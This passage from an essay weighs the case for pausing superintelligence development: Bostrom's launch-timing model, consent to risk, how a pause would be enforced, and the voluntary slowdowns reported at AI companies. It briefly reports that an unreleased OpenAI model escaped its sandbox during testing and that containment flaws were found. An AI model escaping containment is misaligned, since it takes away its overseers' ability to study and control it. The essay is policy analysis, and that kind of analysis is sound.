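Some of this disagreement is about facts. In Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch if the risk is extremely high and research does little to reduce it, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares see the situation. If they are right about the risk, even someone who cares only about people alive today should oppose superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about when people will learn the most. Bostrom expects research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study, so he puts the pause after AGI becomes available. That plan works only if researchers can contain the system while they study it, and the flaws that OpenAI's agents found are a reason to doubt that they can. If a system could escape during the tests, building it would already carry much of the risk, as building a mirror bacterium would.

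A long pause now has the opposite weakness. If researchers can learn little from today's systems, they gain little by waiting, and people die in the meantime. But the break-out tests at OpenAI revealed previously unknown flaws, so researchers can learn something from existing systems. Supporters of a pause would have a stronger case if they said what they expect researchers to find out and how it would change the decision.

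Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for other work. He notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if one also counts people who might live later. Barnett objects that such reasoning lets a vast number of possible people outweigh everyone now alive. One can agree with him that living people must count for a great deal and still think, as Jonas did, that ending humanity would be worse than the sum of their deaths.

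Even for living people, the harm from delay depends on what else might save them. Aguirre expects Tool AI to speed up medical research without the dangers of AGI. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that other means would greatly reduce ageing. He works out how lower death rates would change the best launch date but does not estimate how likely those lower rates are, although his conclusion depends on that likelihood.

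The arguments for releasing superintelligence and for delaying it both rely on outcomes that nobody has seen. Anyone who demands a credible mechanism before accepting that AI could kill everyone should also demand one before accepting that it could let people live for 1,400 years. People will certainly die during a delay, but nobody knows how many of those deaths superintelligence would prevent.

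### Consent to the risk

The comparison with surgery is misleading in one respect, because a heart patient decides about his own life and can refuse the operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Bostrom himself observes that people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and less time to wait, while healthy young people have more reason to want a safer launch. Everyone shares the same launch date, so it can't be the best one for each group.

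A pause reduces the negative liberty of companies, researchers and customers, and it may deprive a dying woman of the only treatment that would have saved her. Going ahead exposes people to a risk they would have refused, and if it leads to a permanent loss of control or to lock-in, it also takes away their freedom over time. Either course overrides somebody, so requiring everyone's consent would rule out both.

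The two courses still differ in who holds the power to decide. A few executives can now expose billions of people to a risk, and those people can do little to stop them. That is domination in the republican sense, even if the executives are careful. Aguirre says large majorities of the public want slower and more careful development. A majority can't consent on behalf of the minority, but a decision legislators make in public and can change later is less arbitrary than one a company makes in private.

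Hansson's rule about fair systems of risk also applies to both release and delay. A company that imposes a risk on everyone should be able to show that everyone would share fairly in the benefits. A government that imposes a pause has an obligation to those who might die because of it, which it could partly meet by funding medical research that uses narrower AI systems.

### Enforcement and concentrated power

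A pause needs enforcement, which Bostrom warns could push the world in a totalitarian direction. In 2019 he had proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some technology might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation. He argued that such a world could become stable only with much more preventive policing and global governance. But the police or the world government could themselves become the danger, since surveillance that could enforce a wise ban could also keep a tyrant in power. Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant institution that watches everyone closely enough to stop them building weapons or a rival institution.

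Nielsen, too, recognises that surveillance gives power to those who do the watching, though he notes that it has helped make aviation, nuclear power and buildings safer. He hopes for methods that let inspectors check one fact without learning everything else. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could screen an encrypted order for dangerous sequences without reading the rest. He says nobody yet knows how to build a whole system of this kind.

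What a rule covers determines how intrusive its enforcement has to be. Aguirre's caps would apply mainly to large collections of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, so inspectors could monitor factories and data centres rather than private homes. A ban on research into algorithms, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is harder to enforce without monitoring what researchers write and say.

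A short pause is easier to combine with a free society than a permanent one, unless the ban also slows research on algorithms and chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best earlier systems within a year. If algorithms and chips keep improving, a rule that at first covers only a few data centres may eventually have to cover ordinary computers. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could fail, along with a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

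Doing nothing does not keep power dispersed either. Aguirre expects a race to AGI to concentrate power in a few giant companies, or in governments that take them over. An exemption for national security could make this worse because, as Bostrom notes, it might move the work into military programmes with less public oversight. It is better to compare kinds of control by how many people are watched under each, who can overrule the watchers, and whether the people under it could end it.

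### Pauses and the ability to pause

A government can build the means to enforce a pause without stopping anyone's work. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed, asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, though it did not ask for a pause.

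The example of the weights shows how useful such tools could be. When q is 9/10, a company acting alone does better by publishing than by waiting. If all companies could verify that the others were waiting, q would fall to 0 and waiting would be worth 40. Building the tools does not delay anyone's medicine, so people who disagree about the risk can still support it. But a system for inspecting data centres could also help a government that wanted a monopoly on AI. In a comment published with the statement, one signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

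Competition has already weakened one safety pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the AI company Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Companies have nevertheless paused on their own. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. The company paused again after the internet incident in September and resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. Like the recombinant DNA moratorium, these pauses had a definite purpose and were easy to lift. OpenAI, however, decided for itself when its defences were good enough. It said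 it had repaired the flaws METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the repairs.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours. Putting the agreement into practice was harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and gives no one the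 power to stop a company that breaks it.

Anthropic took a more concrete step on 30 November, when it postponed pre-training of its next model, the long first stage of building it, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up some of the lost time, and that the company will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by January. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and related work, joining dozens of engineers who have already moved.

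Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the field before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work, and to let a regulator extend it. These waits address the fear that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check them. Like other waiting periods, they help only if testers learn something useful in that time.

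OpenAI's leaders answered the same day with a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for each level of capability before moving to it, and the limit could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently. The proposal does not specify the role of governments or the consequences for a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants Congress to authorise auditors and give a regulator power to block dangerous models.

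Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts it, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while AI has become a prominent political issue. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, which also gives it a financial interest in slower spending. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has an interest in faster spending and opposes a slowdown. These motives are reasons to let independent people set the thresholds, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

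Companies that agree to slow down together may also be breaking the laws against cartels, which can prohibit competitors from agreeing to produce less. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Legislators could avoid that problem by ordering a pause, but only within their own country. Companies elsewhere could carry on, and without the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* requested, nobody could reliably tell whether they had stopped.
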